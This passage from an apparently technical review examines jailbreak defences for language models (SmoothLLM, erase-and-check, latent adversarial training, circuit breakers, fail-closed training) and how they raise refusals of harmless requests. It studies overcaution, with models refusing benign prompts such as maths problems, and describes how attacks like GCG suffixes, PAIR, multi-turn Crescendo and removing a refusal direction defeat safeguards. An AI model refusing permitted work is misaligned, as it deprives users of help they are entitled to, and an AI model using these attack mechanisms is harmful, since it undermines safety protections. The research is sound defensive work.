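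SmoothLLM seems to preserve a model's knowledge but make it refuse more harmless requests. Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested it on seven models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions fell by at most one percentage point. On 500 prompts that merely sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", every model refused more often, and the average refusal rate rose from 15% to 24%. Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama 2, had the largest increase, from 11% to 29%. Half the prompts came from a category labeled controversial, so some refusals may have been reasonable. Panda, Nizar and Wick, in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, also report high over-refusal rates for prominent defences on Llama 2 models.

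*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested all three methods on six newer open models and found that none reliably stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

### From noise to a certified radius

SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing adapt randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images and which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. With only two classes, the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues derived simplifies to

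R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the winner's share of the vote and Φ is the normal distribution function.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance s. The noisy copies now cluster around a slightly different point, but the old and new clusters overlap. The attacker does best if all the points where the classifier gives the other answer lie on the side the input is moving towards. Even then, the winner's share falls only to

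Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − s/σ)

If σ = 0.5 and the winner has 90% of the vote, moving the input by 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 61%. Its share can't fall to half until the input has moved 0.64, which is the certified radius.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for networks of any size. The bounds for the transformers in the previous section were enormous because they came from multiplying the limits on every layer. Smoothing bounds the result of the vote directly, since Φ⁻¹ of an answer's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

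In practice, the shares have to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so even a unanimous vote can't prove that p₁ is 100%. This limits R to about 4σ, so a larger radius requires more noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of images within a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% within a radius of 3.

### How smoothing removes small regions

For example, a classifier might take a single number and answer "yes" between −1 and 1 and "no" everywhere else. If the input is 0 and σ is 1, about 68% of the noisy copies stay between −1 and 1, so the majority vote is "yes". If σ is 2, only 38% do. Since 0 is the most favourable input for "yes", the smoothed classifier with σ = 2 answers "no" to every input.

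Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that regions of limited size shrink in this way and eventually vanish as the noise increases. In their CIFAR-10 tests of networks trained on noisy images, raising σ from 0.12 to 1 reduced accuracy from 93% to 73% on the easiest class and from 68% to 21% on the hardest. The effect was much stronger without training on noisy images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls these disparities a serious fairness issue and a reason to use less noise.

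Something similar could happen with prompts. Instructions with an unusual condition, such as "unless the patient objects", may occupy a small region surrounded by instructions that call for the usual response, and smoothing would then favour that response. We can't tell from the image experiments how common this is in text, where the alterations are also very different from Gaussian noise.

### Voting over damaged prompts

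*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. The method makes N copies of a prompt and alters a percentage q of the characters in each. It can replace characters at random positions, replace a continuous run of them, or insert new ones. The model responds to every copy, and a judge decides whether each response is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen response from those that match the majority verdict.

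The certificate covers attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. It assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. If α is the chance that a single copy defeats the attack, the chance that the vote does so is

Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 0.8 and five copies, this gives 94%.

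The result depends heavily on k, the number of character changes needed to defeat the attack. In the attacks on Llama 2 that Robey and colleagues used, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the characters changes about nine in the suffix. If five changes are enough, the attack will fail in about 99% of copies. If it takes ten, the attack will fail in only about 40%, and the vote will usually not block it. A fluent jailbreak may have no fragile suffix, in which case the certificate doesn't apply.

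*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the sharp threshold at k with a probabilistic one, estimated from how often real attacks succeed after a given number of changes. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the guarantee then depends on the attacks and models tested. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends optimized nonsense to a prompt, from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna. Performance on ordinary tasks fell more than in Mai and colleagues' evaluation. With 5% of characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. IFEval scores fell roughly in proportion to the percentage of characters altered.

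### Whether a "not" survives

Suppose the hospital clerk asks a model not to include patients' names, and SmoothLLM randomly replaces 10% of the characters in each copy of the prompt. Each letter of "not" has a 90% chance of staying the same, so the word stays intact in about 73% of copies (0.9³). At 20%, it stays intact in only about 51% (0.8³).

If the model included the names whenever "not" was damaged, a majority vote on whether to include them would give the right answer this often:

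| Number of copies | 10% of characters altered | 20% of characters altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 51% |
| 3 | 82% | 52% |
| 5 | 87% | 52% |
| 9 | 93% | 53% |

Voting helps at 10% but barely helps at 20%. Above about 21%, "not" stays intact in fewer than half of the copies, so adding more copies makes the wrong answer more likely.

These figures overstate the harm, because a capable model can often recover a damaged word from context. Most random replacements produce something like "n#t", and very few turn "not" into "now". Replacing a continuous run of characters also does less damage. In a 100-character prompt, a ten-character run hits a "not" near the middle only about 13% of the time. This may be why Robey and colleagues found that replacing runs usually preserved ordinary performance best.

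But SmoothLLM votes only on whether the responses are jailbreaks, not on whether to include the names. A summary is harmless with or without them, so the clerk receives the response to a single damaged copy, and the figures in the first row apply however many copies the method makes.

One remedy is to use the damaged copies only to detect attacks. Robey and colleagues tested a variant that answers the original prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak. Its IFEval scores matched those of the undefended model, and the team reported similar protection against attacks. As they describe it, however, the vote also finds no jailbreak when the model refuses the damaged copies of an attack, so answering the original prompt could let the attack through. It would be safer to answer the original only if the model had also answered the copies.

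Another remedy is to repair the altered copies of the prompt before giving them to the model, as in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). This should usually turn "n#t" back into "not", but it could also restore parts of an attack.

### Voting over paraphrases

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) replaced random damage with seven kinds of rewriting, including spelling correction, paraphrase, translation and summary. The model itself rewrites the prompt and responds to each version. As in SmoothLLM, the vote decides only whether to refuse, and the user gets the response to one of the rewritten prompts. The method has no certificate and relies on the assumption that rewriting disrupts attacks but preserves honest requests.

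The researchers compared it with the other two defences. The table shows the percentage of responses that satisfied IFEval's constraints and the percentage of PAIR attacks that succeeded. In PAIR, one language model writes persuasive prompts to jailbreak another.

| Defence | Vicuna IFEval | Vicuna PAIR success | GPT-3.5 IFEval | GPT-3.5 PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 100 | 60.8 | 92 |
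| SmoothLLM, random replacement | 18.7 | 46 | 38.3 | 60 |
| Erase-and-check | 22.9 | 10 | 48.1 | 12 |
| Spelling correction only | 42.9 | 52 | 55.5 | 62 |
| Summaries only | 29.1 | 28 | 42.5 | 34 |
| Random choice of rewriting | 30.7 | 44 | 48.4 | 38 |
| Learned choice of rewriting | 44.2 | 20 | 58.7 | 28 |

SmoothLLM hurt performance far more on IFEval than on Mai and colleagues' multiple-choice test. IFEval may be more sensitive because a response can fail if the model misreads a single word limit or formatting rule, whereas a long question often still makes sense with a few garbled words. The two teams may also have altered different numbers of characters.

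Rewriting has a similar problem. Summarizing prompts gave more protection than correcting their spelling, but it also lowered IFEval scores much more, probably because the summaries dropped or changed some of the instructions. Choosing a rewrite at random didn't avoid the trade-off.

The learned version uses a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. It mostly summarized or reformatted attacks, and corrected spelling or changed verb tense in ordinary requests. It therefore preserved responsiveness largely by leaving ordinary requests almost unchanged. This supports the view that the loss of responsiveness depends on how well a method distinguishes the changes it should ignore from those it should follow.

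Ji and colleagues trained the network on examples from IFEval and PAIR, which probably helped its scores, although they tested it on different prompts. It also did well on AlpacaEval, which wasn't in its training data. Vicuna's win rate there fell from 86.9% to only 84.4% with the learned choice, but to 68.2% with random choice. Llama 2 fared worse, and its IFEval score fell from 44.7% to 31.1% even with the learned choice.

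### Guarantees in one direction

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't assume attacks are fragile. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d. It runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the request itself, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have caught the request on its own.

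The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without a suffix. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small language model that the team trained for the task. With d = 20, Llama 2 correctly labeled 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT 98%. But the team had generated those safe prompts itself, and Ji and colleagues found many more false alarms on IFEval.

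Checking more versions of a prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. With d = 20, the filter checks 21 versions. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, erase-and-check would reject 19% of safe prompts. The real rate should be lower because the versions are similar and their errors overlap. Deletion can also remove the word that makes a request harmless, as when "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a Python".

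The certificate can guarantee a false refusal. If the filter flags "How do I kill someone", erase-and-check must also reject "How do I kill someone in a video game", because deleting the last four words turns the second prompt into the first. The certified radii around a harmful prompt and a harmless one can't add up to more than the distance between them, so a broad guarantee around harmful requests rules out a broad guarantee around harmless requests nearby.

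This asymmetry means a certificate for refusing harmful prompts doesn't measure how often a model answers harmless ones. SmoothLLM's certificate is also one-sided, since it gives only the probability of avoiding a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues explicitly don't certify that a safe prompt will stay safe under attack, because users have little reason to make their own requests look harmful. But an outsider might plant a threatening sentence in a document so that an assistant refuses to summarize it.

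As with synonym lists, a guarantee in both directions can still cover an edit that should change the answer. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) measures distance by the number of tokens an attacker replaces, and assumes that the attacker doesn't change certain structural tokens. A radius of one token could therefore cover the change from "now due" to "not due". That is harmless if the classifier only decides whether a prompt is dangerous, but it would cause harm if the model had to decide whether to pay a bill.

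Better filters can reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe, which probably contributed to its 98% accuracy. But this training can't solve the problem with the video game question, because its shortened version is a request the filter should flag.

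## Jailbreak training and the refusal of harmless requests

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check don't change a model's weights. Developers can also train a model to keep refusing a harmful request when someone alters the request to get an answer. This usually makes jailbreaks much rarer, but it often makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. The effect on harmless requests ranges from no measurable change to one model's refusal of nine in ten of XSTest's safe prompts. Much of this variation seems to come from the training data, especially whether it includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

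### From words to embeddings

Early adversarial training for chatbots altered the text of prompts. In R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, a program searches for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and the model then learns to refuse the altered request. The search is slow because the program can't change a word by a tiny amount and see which way the output moves. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to alter one prompt. Their own method perturbs the prompt's embeddings instead and needs 20 passes.

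Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimizes

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

Here f is the probability the model gives to a reply, x is a harmful prompt's embeddings, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful reply. Within a size limit, δ is the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The last term protects ordinary behaviour by training the model to give a helpful answer yᵤ to a harmless request xᵤ. Mazeika and colleagues had found that without such a term, the model could learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

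CAT perturbs only harmful prompts, whereas FreeLB, the earlier method for BERT, perturbed every sentence and kept its label fixed. CAT therefore teaches the model that a harmful prompt stays harmful after a small change, but doesn't teach it the same about harmless prompts. Because of the limit on certified radii, widening the region of refusal around harmful prompts can shrink the region around nearby harmless prompts in which the model still answers.

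Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a version called CAPO that needs no harmless examples. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀, through the quantity

h = log [ f(y | x + δ) / f(ŷ | x + δ) ] − log [ f₀(y | x) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

and minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The model should then favour the refusal over the harmful reply, even under attack, by odds e² or about 7.4 times those of the original model without an attack. Going further increases the loss, so the model has no reason to drift towards refusing everything.

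### Refusals that ordinary tests missed

Xhonneux and colleagues measured over-refusal by asking their models 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, none of which calls for a refusal. The table shows how many each model refused.

| Starting model | Before | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 217 | – | 308 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0 | 20 | 2 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 20 | – | – |
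| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |

The R2D2 model isn't an exact match for the others in its row, because Mazeika and colleagues trained it from the base version of Mistral 7B, on which Zephyr is also built. CAPO did better than CAT on the two models trained with both methods, but those models refused little even with CAT, so we can't tell from CAPO's results whether it would have prevented Zephyr's 217 refusals.

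The usual way of scoring MMLU hides these refusals because it leaves out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation. Scored that way, the R2D2 model got 61.7% of questions right, compared with 60.3% for Zephyr.

Refusals were much more common on requests that sounded like the training data. Many harmful prompts in that data were commands, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The R2D2 model answered 17 of them. Phi-3 answered 39 before training, 26 after CAT and 36 after CAPO. Gemma answered all 40 in every version.

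A model can also get worse without refusing. Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 5.8 to 4.6 out of 10 with either method, a drop that counting refusals alone would not have shown.

### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's internal activations, which the model computes from the prompt and uses to produce its reply. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the activations for a harmful prompt at four layers to make a harmful reply likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. They chose activations because deeper layers represent more abstract features of a text, so one perturbation may represent the effect of many different wordings.

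To protect ordinary behaviour, they alternated this with training on harmless conversations or, for Llama 3 8B, penalized changes in the model's predictions on those conversations. LAT, combined with refusal training and perturbed embeddings, cut the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama 3 from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of harmful ones, down from 100%. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

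In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced the search for a perturbation with a simple calculation. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. They call this difference the refusal feature because it helps determine whether the model refuses. Successful jailbreaks of several kinds shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction, making the activations on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones.

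Their method, ReFAT, removes this feature from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. The loss is

−p · log f(y | H(x) − R) − (1 − p) · log f(y | H(x)) − log f(yᵤ | H(xᵤ))

where H(x) is the activations on a prompt, R is the refusal feature and p is the chance of removing it. As in CAT, the last term trains helpful answers to harmless requests. The researchers also added 150 XSTest prompts to the training data, to discourage refusals of requests that only sound dangerous.

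### Separating the perturbation from the refusals

Adversarial training could cause over-refusal through its perturbations, its many examples of refusing, or both. To separate these effects, Yu and colleagues also trained each model on the same harmful requests and refusals without perturbations (p = 0). The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out XSTest prompts that each model answered, and the success rate of PAIR attacks.

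| Model | XSTest: original | XSTest: refusals only | XSTest: ReFAT | PAIR: original | PAIR: refusals only | PAIR: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 89.2 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 |

The perturbations made every model much harder to jailbreak without making any of them more likely to refuse a safe prompt. Mistral refused more safe prompts after training, but the increase was the same when it was trained without perturbations. MMLU accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

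This is some of the best evidence that a model can be trained to ignore small input changes without becoming less responsive to legitimate instructions, because the compared models differ mainly in whether training made them insensitive to a perturbation. However, the training data included XSTest prompts, so the test prompts were unusually similar to it. The team also scored answers with three classifiers built to detect harmful text, which may not reliably recognize a refusal.

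Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar result for refusals but not for knowledge. Llama 3 answered 99.8% of their harmless requests after LAT, compared with 100% after refusal training alone, but its MMLU accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 63.9%.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attacks vary endlessly but all have to make the model produce harmful text. They therefore trained the model to scramble the internal representations that lead to such text, whatever the prompt. This method, called circuit breakers, uses no adversarial perturbations in training.

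If r(x) is the new model's representation of a text and r₀(x) the original model's, the loss on a harmful example is

max(0, cos(r(x), r₀(x)))

The first loss reaches zero once the angle between the new representation and the old one is at least 90 degrees. The second loss, used on harmless examples, is ‖r(x) − r₀(x)‖, which penalizes any change in the representation. Training starts with more weight on the first loss and gradually shifts towards the second. The harmless examples again included XSTest prompts.

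Across ten kinds of test, including plain harmful requests, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. The team measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from the WildChat collection, which real people had sent to GPT-4. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for the R2D2 model. Llama 3's rose from 2.2% to 6.2% (from 11 requests to 31).

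These percentages are small, but most of the requests probably did not resemble harmful ones. A rise of four percentage points in refusals of ordinary requests could affect more people than a much larger rise on specially written borderline prompts. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed.

Zou and colleagues also tried training a small separate network to stop the chatbot when its activations looked harmful, without changing the chatbot's weights. They set this detector to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the models with circuit breakers did. On five of the tests, the rate of harmful replies averaged 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so it may protect less well than these results suggest. Still, its refusals of ordinary requests come from mistaking harmless text for harmful text,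 not from a loss of sensitivity in the chatbot, which hadn't changed.

### Harmless requests near the boundary

Circuit breakers caused more refusals of harmless requests when developers tried to protect longer conversations. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the harmful purpose emerges over several messages, many of which look innocent on their own. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such conversations to the harmful examples for Qwen2.5 7B and then tried two ways to reduce the resulting refusals. The table shows the success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, and the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused in three tests. PHTest, like OR-Bench, consists of machine-written prompts that only seem harmful.

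| Training | Crescendo success | PHTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Single-turn harmful examples | 30 | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| Multi-turn examples added | 12 | 44 | 34 | 20 |
| Harmless lookalikes added | 16 | 25 | 6 | 18 |
| Separation loss added | 16 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The multi-turn examples cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 12%, but refusals on PHTest rose from 15% to 44%. Coding and mathematics scores changed by about one point or less, so a standard test of ability would not have shown the rise in refusals.

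The lookalikes were 500 harmless prompts from the collection behind OR-Bench, each paired with a helpful answer. Training on them brought refusals on OR-Bench back down to 6% but barely reduced them on XSTest, whose prompts are handwritten. The model had apparently learned to answer one style of borderline prompt. Adding more lookalikes reduced refusals further but made multi-turn attacks much more successful.

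The separation loss worked on both kinds of test. It is

max(0, cos(r(refusal), r₀(lookalike)))

so it pushes the model's representation of a refused harmful request away from its original representation of an answered lookalike. This resembles the loss that Hadsell and colleagues used for pairs marked "different", and it supports the view that the cost depends on which differences the training marks as important. With both additions, the model refused about as many harmless prompts as it had before the multi-turn examples, and Crescendo succeeded about half as often.

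Lu and colleagues' method undid less of the increase in refusals on other models. On PHTest, Llama 3 8B refused 14% of prompts originally, 52% with ordinary circuit breakers and 29% with their method.

### Several routes to refusal

Newer methods now use those from 2024 as baselines. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing a single direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing. ReFAT trains a model to refuse without that direction, but the model may then depend on another one. Coalson and Hong therefore train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they find the direction on which refusal now depends, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them.

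Their loss is the usual one for producing a refusal, plus λ times the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on harmless prompts, which is zero when the predictions match. The harmless prompts were 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts from XSTest. The original model wrote all the target answers, so the training did not push the model towards another model's style.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 4.5% for CAT and about 28% for the original models. The next table shows the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

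| Model | Original | CAT | LAT | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72 | 20 | 10 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 18 | 60 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 64 | 76 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 58 | 86 | 96 |

Fail-closed training did best on every model, but the average share of harmless prompts answered still fell from 92% to 80%. The test had only 50 prompts, so each answer counts for two percentage points, and fail-closed training had an advantage because it included other XSTest prompts. That advantage mattered less on 1,000 ordinary instructions, of which models answered 96% to 98% after fail-closed training, 87% to 98% after LAT, and 85% to 99% after CAT.

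Changing fewer weights may help. When Coalson and Hong trained a set of added weights about 5% of the model's size, Gemma 2 9B answered 94.4% of harmless prompts on average across the two tests, up from 86.1%, with similar protection against attacks.

### Different scores for the same method

CAT's score for Llama 3 8B in that table is 18%. Yu and colleagues reported 96.6% for the same method and starting model, also on XSTest. The two teams may have trained CAT with different data and settings, which might explain the gap.

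That explanation works less well for LAT, which scored 60% in Coalson and Hong's tests and 98% in those of Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and Coalson and Hong used official releases where they existed, so both teams probably tested the same weights. But they used different prompts and scored the answers differently. Coalson and Hong counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases typical of refusals, which can misclassify a helpful answer that opens with an apology. Classifiers built to detect harmful text may make the opposite mistake.

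The flat XSTest scores for ReFAT are therefore less reassuring than they appear. The same scoring can detect large increases in refusals, since the score fell from 92.4% to 80.0% when Yu and colleagues trained Mistral with R2D2, but it may miss small ones. Comparing over-refusal rates from different papers is unreliable even when the benchmark has the same name.

### One refusal, two kinds of error

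The same refusal can be both an obstinate error and a fickle one, depending on which prompt it is compared with. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. The error is obstinate compared with "How do I kill a person?", because the model refuses both requests even though they mean different things. It is fickle compared with "How do I stop a Python process?", because the model answers that request even though it means the same thing.

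The difference between obstinate and fickle errors helps show what caused a refusal. A model that has become less sensitive to its input should make more obstinate errors, while a fickle error means that the model reacted too strongly to a word. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a set of at least three versions of each request. The table gives invented refusal rates for two models over many such sets.

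| Example | Right response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | Answer | 2% | 38% |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Answer | 40% | 40% |
| "How do I kill a person?" | Refuse | 98% | 98% |

XSTest would give both models the same score because its prompts are like those in the last two rows. The models differ in the first row. In model A, the word "kill" adds 38 percentage points to the refusal rate, so most of its false refusals are fickle as well as obstinate. In model B, it adds only two points, and the model refuses many harmless requests however the user words them. Only model B fits the worry that training for insensitivity makes a model less responsive.

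The R2D2 model behaved more like model A, except that its refusals depended on grammar. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, though it refused them as commands. Training against altered prompts had left it very sensitive to a difference in wording that should not matter.

None of the studies of CAT, LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers or fail-closed training reports refusal rates for matched sets of three requests. Their over-refusal figures don't separate errors caused by overreacting to a word from those caused by a general tendency to refuse.

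### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

A model might overreact to a word because of how it learned to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that most of the wording in a harmful training prompt is harmless. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". When the model learns to refuse the whole prompt, it may link refusal to those phrases too.

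To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt, and they call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. At the third level, the example no longer mentioned a filing cabinet and only asked how to obtain documents safely from an office.

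Training started from a version of Llama 3 8B that already had most of its refusals removed. The loss gives weight α to refusing harmful prompts and 1 − α to answering harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of these harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Prompt | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Level 1 rewording | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
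| Level 2 rewording | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 rewording | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

With α = 1, the training data contained only refusals, and the model refused almost everything. The same collapse occurs when every training pair is labeled "same". With α = 0.2, the refusal rate depended on the wording, falling by 26 percentage points from the trigger to the third level. The extra refusals closer to the trigger resemble those of model A. But the model still refused 45% of the third-level prompts, which were the most distant rewordings, up from 2%. That looks more like model B. Both problems therefore seem to be present, although some of the 45% may be a reaction to familiar content, since even the third-level prompts shared a topic with the training data.

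The training here was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with no perturbations and no penalty on sensitivity. A model can therefore become severely over-cautious without being trained to ignore small input changes. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' result for Mistral, where refusal training alone produced the whole increase.

To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the harmless data with 248 examples built from the triggers. The model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on grade-school mathematics problems, from 57% to 21% on a set of ordinary user questions, and from almost 100% to 59% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The fix was partial, since the last two rates had been 5% and 17% before any of this training. The success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the original 86%.

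The model in this comparison was unusually bad to begin with, refusing 96% of simple mathematics problems, and better-balanced training would leave fewer wrongful refusals to correct. The comparison still suggests that a few examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests can reduce these refusals more than thousands of unrelated examples. Lu and colleagues' lookalikes had a similar effect, and the XSTest prompts in the training data for ReFAT, circuit breakers and fail-closed training probably did too.

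### How models represent refusal

A model could refuse harmless requests because it represents them much like harmful ones. Xue and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2. The harmless questions it refused after training had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the questions it answered did.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama 2 7B before and after an earlier form of LAT, which perturbs activations without aiming for a particular harmful reply. They measured the difference between the model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, then found the directions that accounted for most of it. The top two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in the original model and about 74% after LAT. Training on perturbed embeddings did not have this effect.

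Removing a single refusal direction also disabled refusal more effectively in the model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). That model then refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model and 38% for the one trained on perturbed embeddings. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal across more of them.

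In two-dimensional plots of the model's activations, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more after LAT. If the overlap is real, it's what one would expect from a model that has become less sensitive to the difference. But these plots discard most of the information, and Abbas and colleagues didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests. Their harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, rather than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

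Fail-closed training produces a different structure, in which several directions can each trigger a refusal without the others. When Coalson and Hong added each of their ten directions to Llama 3's activations on harmless prompts, three of them made it refuse more than 90% of the time. Each such direction adds a way for a harmless prompt to trigger a refusal, much as every extra check in erase-and-check adds a chance of a false alarm. Harmless prompts don't seem to have triggered refusals often, though. The five directions that responded to harmful prompts were two to three times as active on those prompts as on ordinary instructions, and the model still answered 92% of the safe XSTest prompts.

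### Comparing models with one another

Cui and colleagues found a strong correlation across many chatbots between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. This does not necessarily mean that making a particular model safer will make it refuse more harmless requests by a similar amount.

A correlation across models between safety and over-refusal can't show whether jailbreak training makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose two developers train their models against jailbreaks. The first model goes from complying with 20% of harmful requests to 10%, and from refusing 5% of harmless ones to 15%. The second starts with worse data and goes from 40% to 30% on harmful requests and from 20% to 30% on harmless ones. In both cases, training reduces compliance with harmful requests by ten percentage points and increases refusal of harmless ones by ten. Yet if we compare only the finished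 models, the safer one also refuses fewer harmless requests, so there appears to be no trade-off. Across many developers of differing skill, the correlation could be positive, negative or zero.

Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 2B to resist jailbreaks, varying only λ, the weight on keeping its predictions for harmless prompts unchanged. Before this training, their four strongest attacks succeeded 55% of the time. With λ = 0, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the model answered 40.8% of harmless prompts, averaged over XSTest and ordinary instructions. With λ = 2, the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, and the model answered 94.5% of harmless prompts. Raising λ from 0 to 2 therefore removed most of the over-refusal but increased the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

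## Training models to answer as if added text were absent

Most training against jailbreaks teaches the model to give a reply that the developer wants, usually a refusal. Consistency training instead teaches the model to give the same reply it gives without the added text. Ignoring added text does no harm when the text is a jailbreak or a misleading hint, but users also add text to give instructions.

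### One prompt pair and three methods

In a post about their research, Irpan, Turner and colleagues use "What is 2+2?" as a clean prompt and "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" as its wrapped version. The model should answer 4 to both.

**Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)**, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the reply. The developer saves the model's reply y to the clean prompt x and trains the model to produce it after the wrapped prompt x̃. The loss is

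−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

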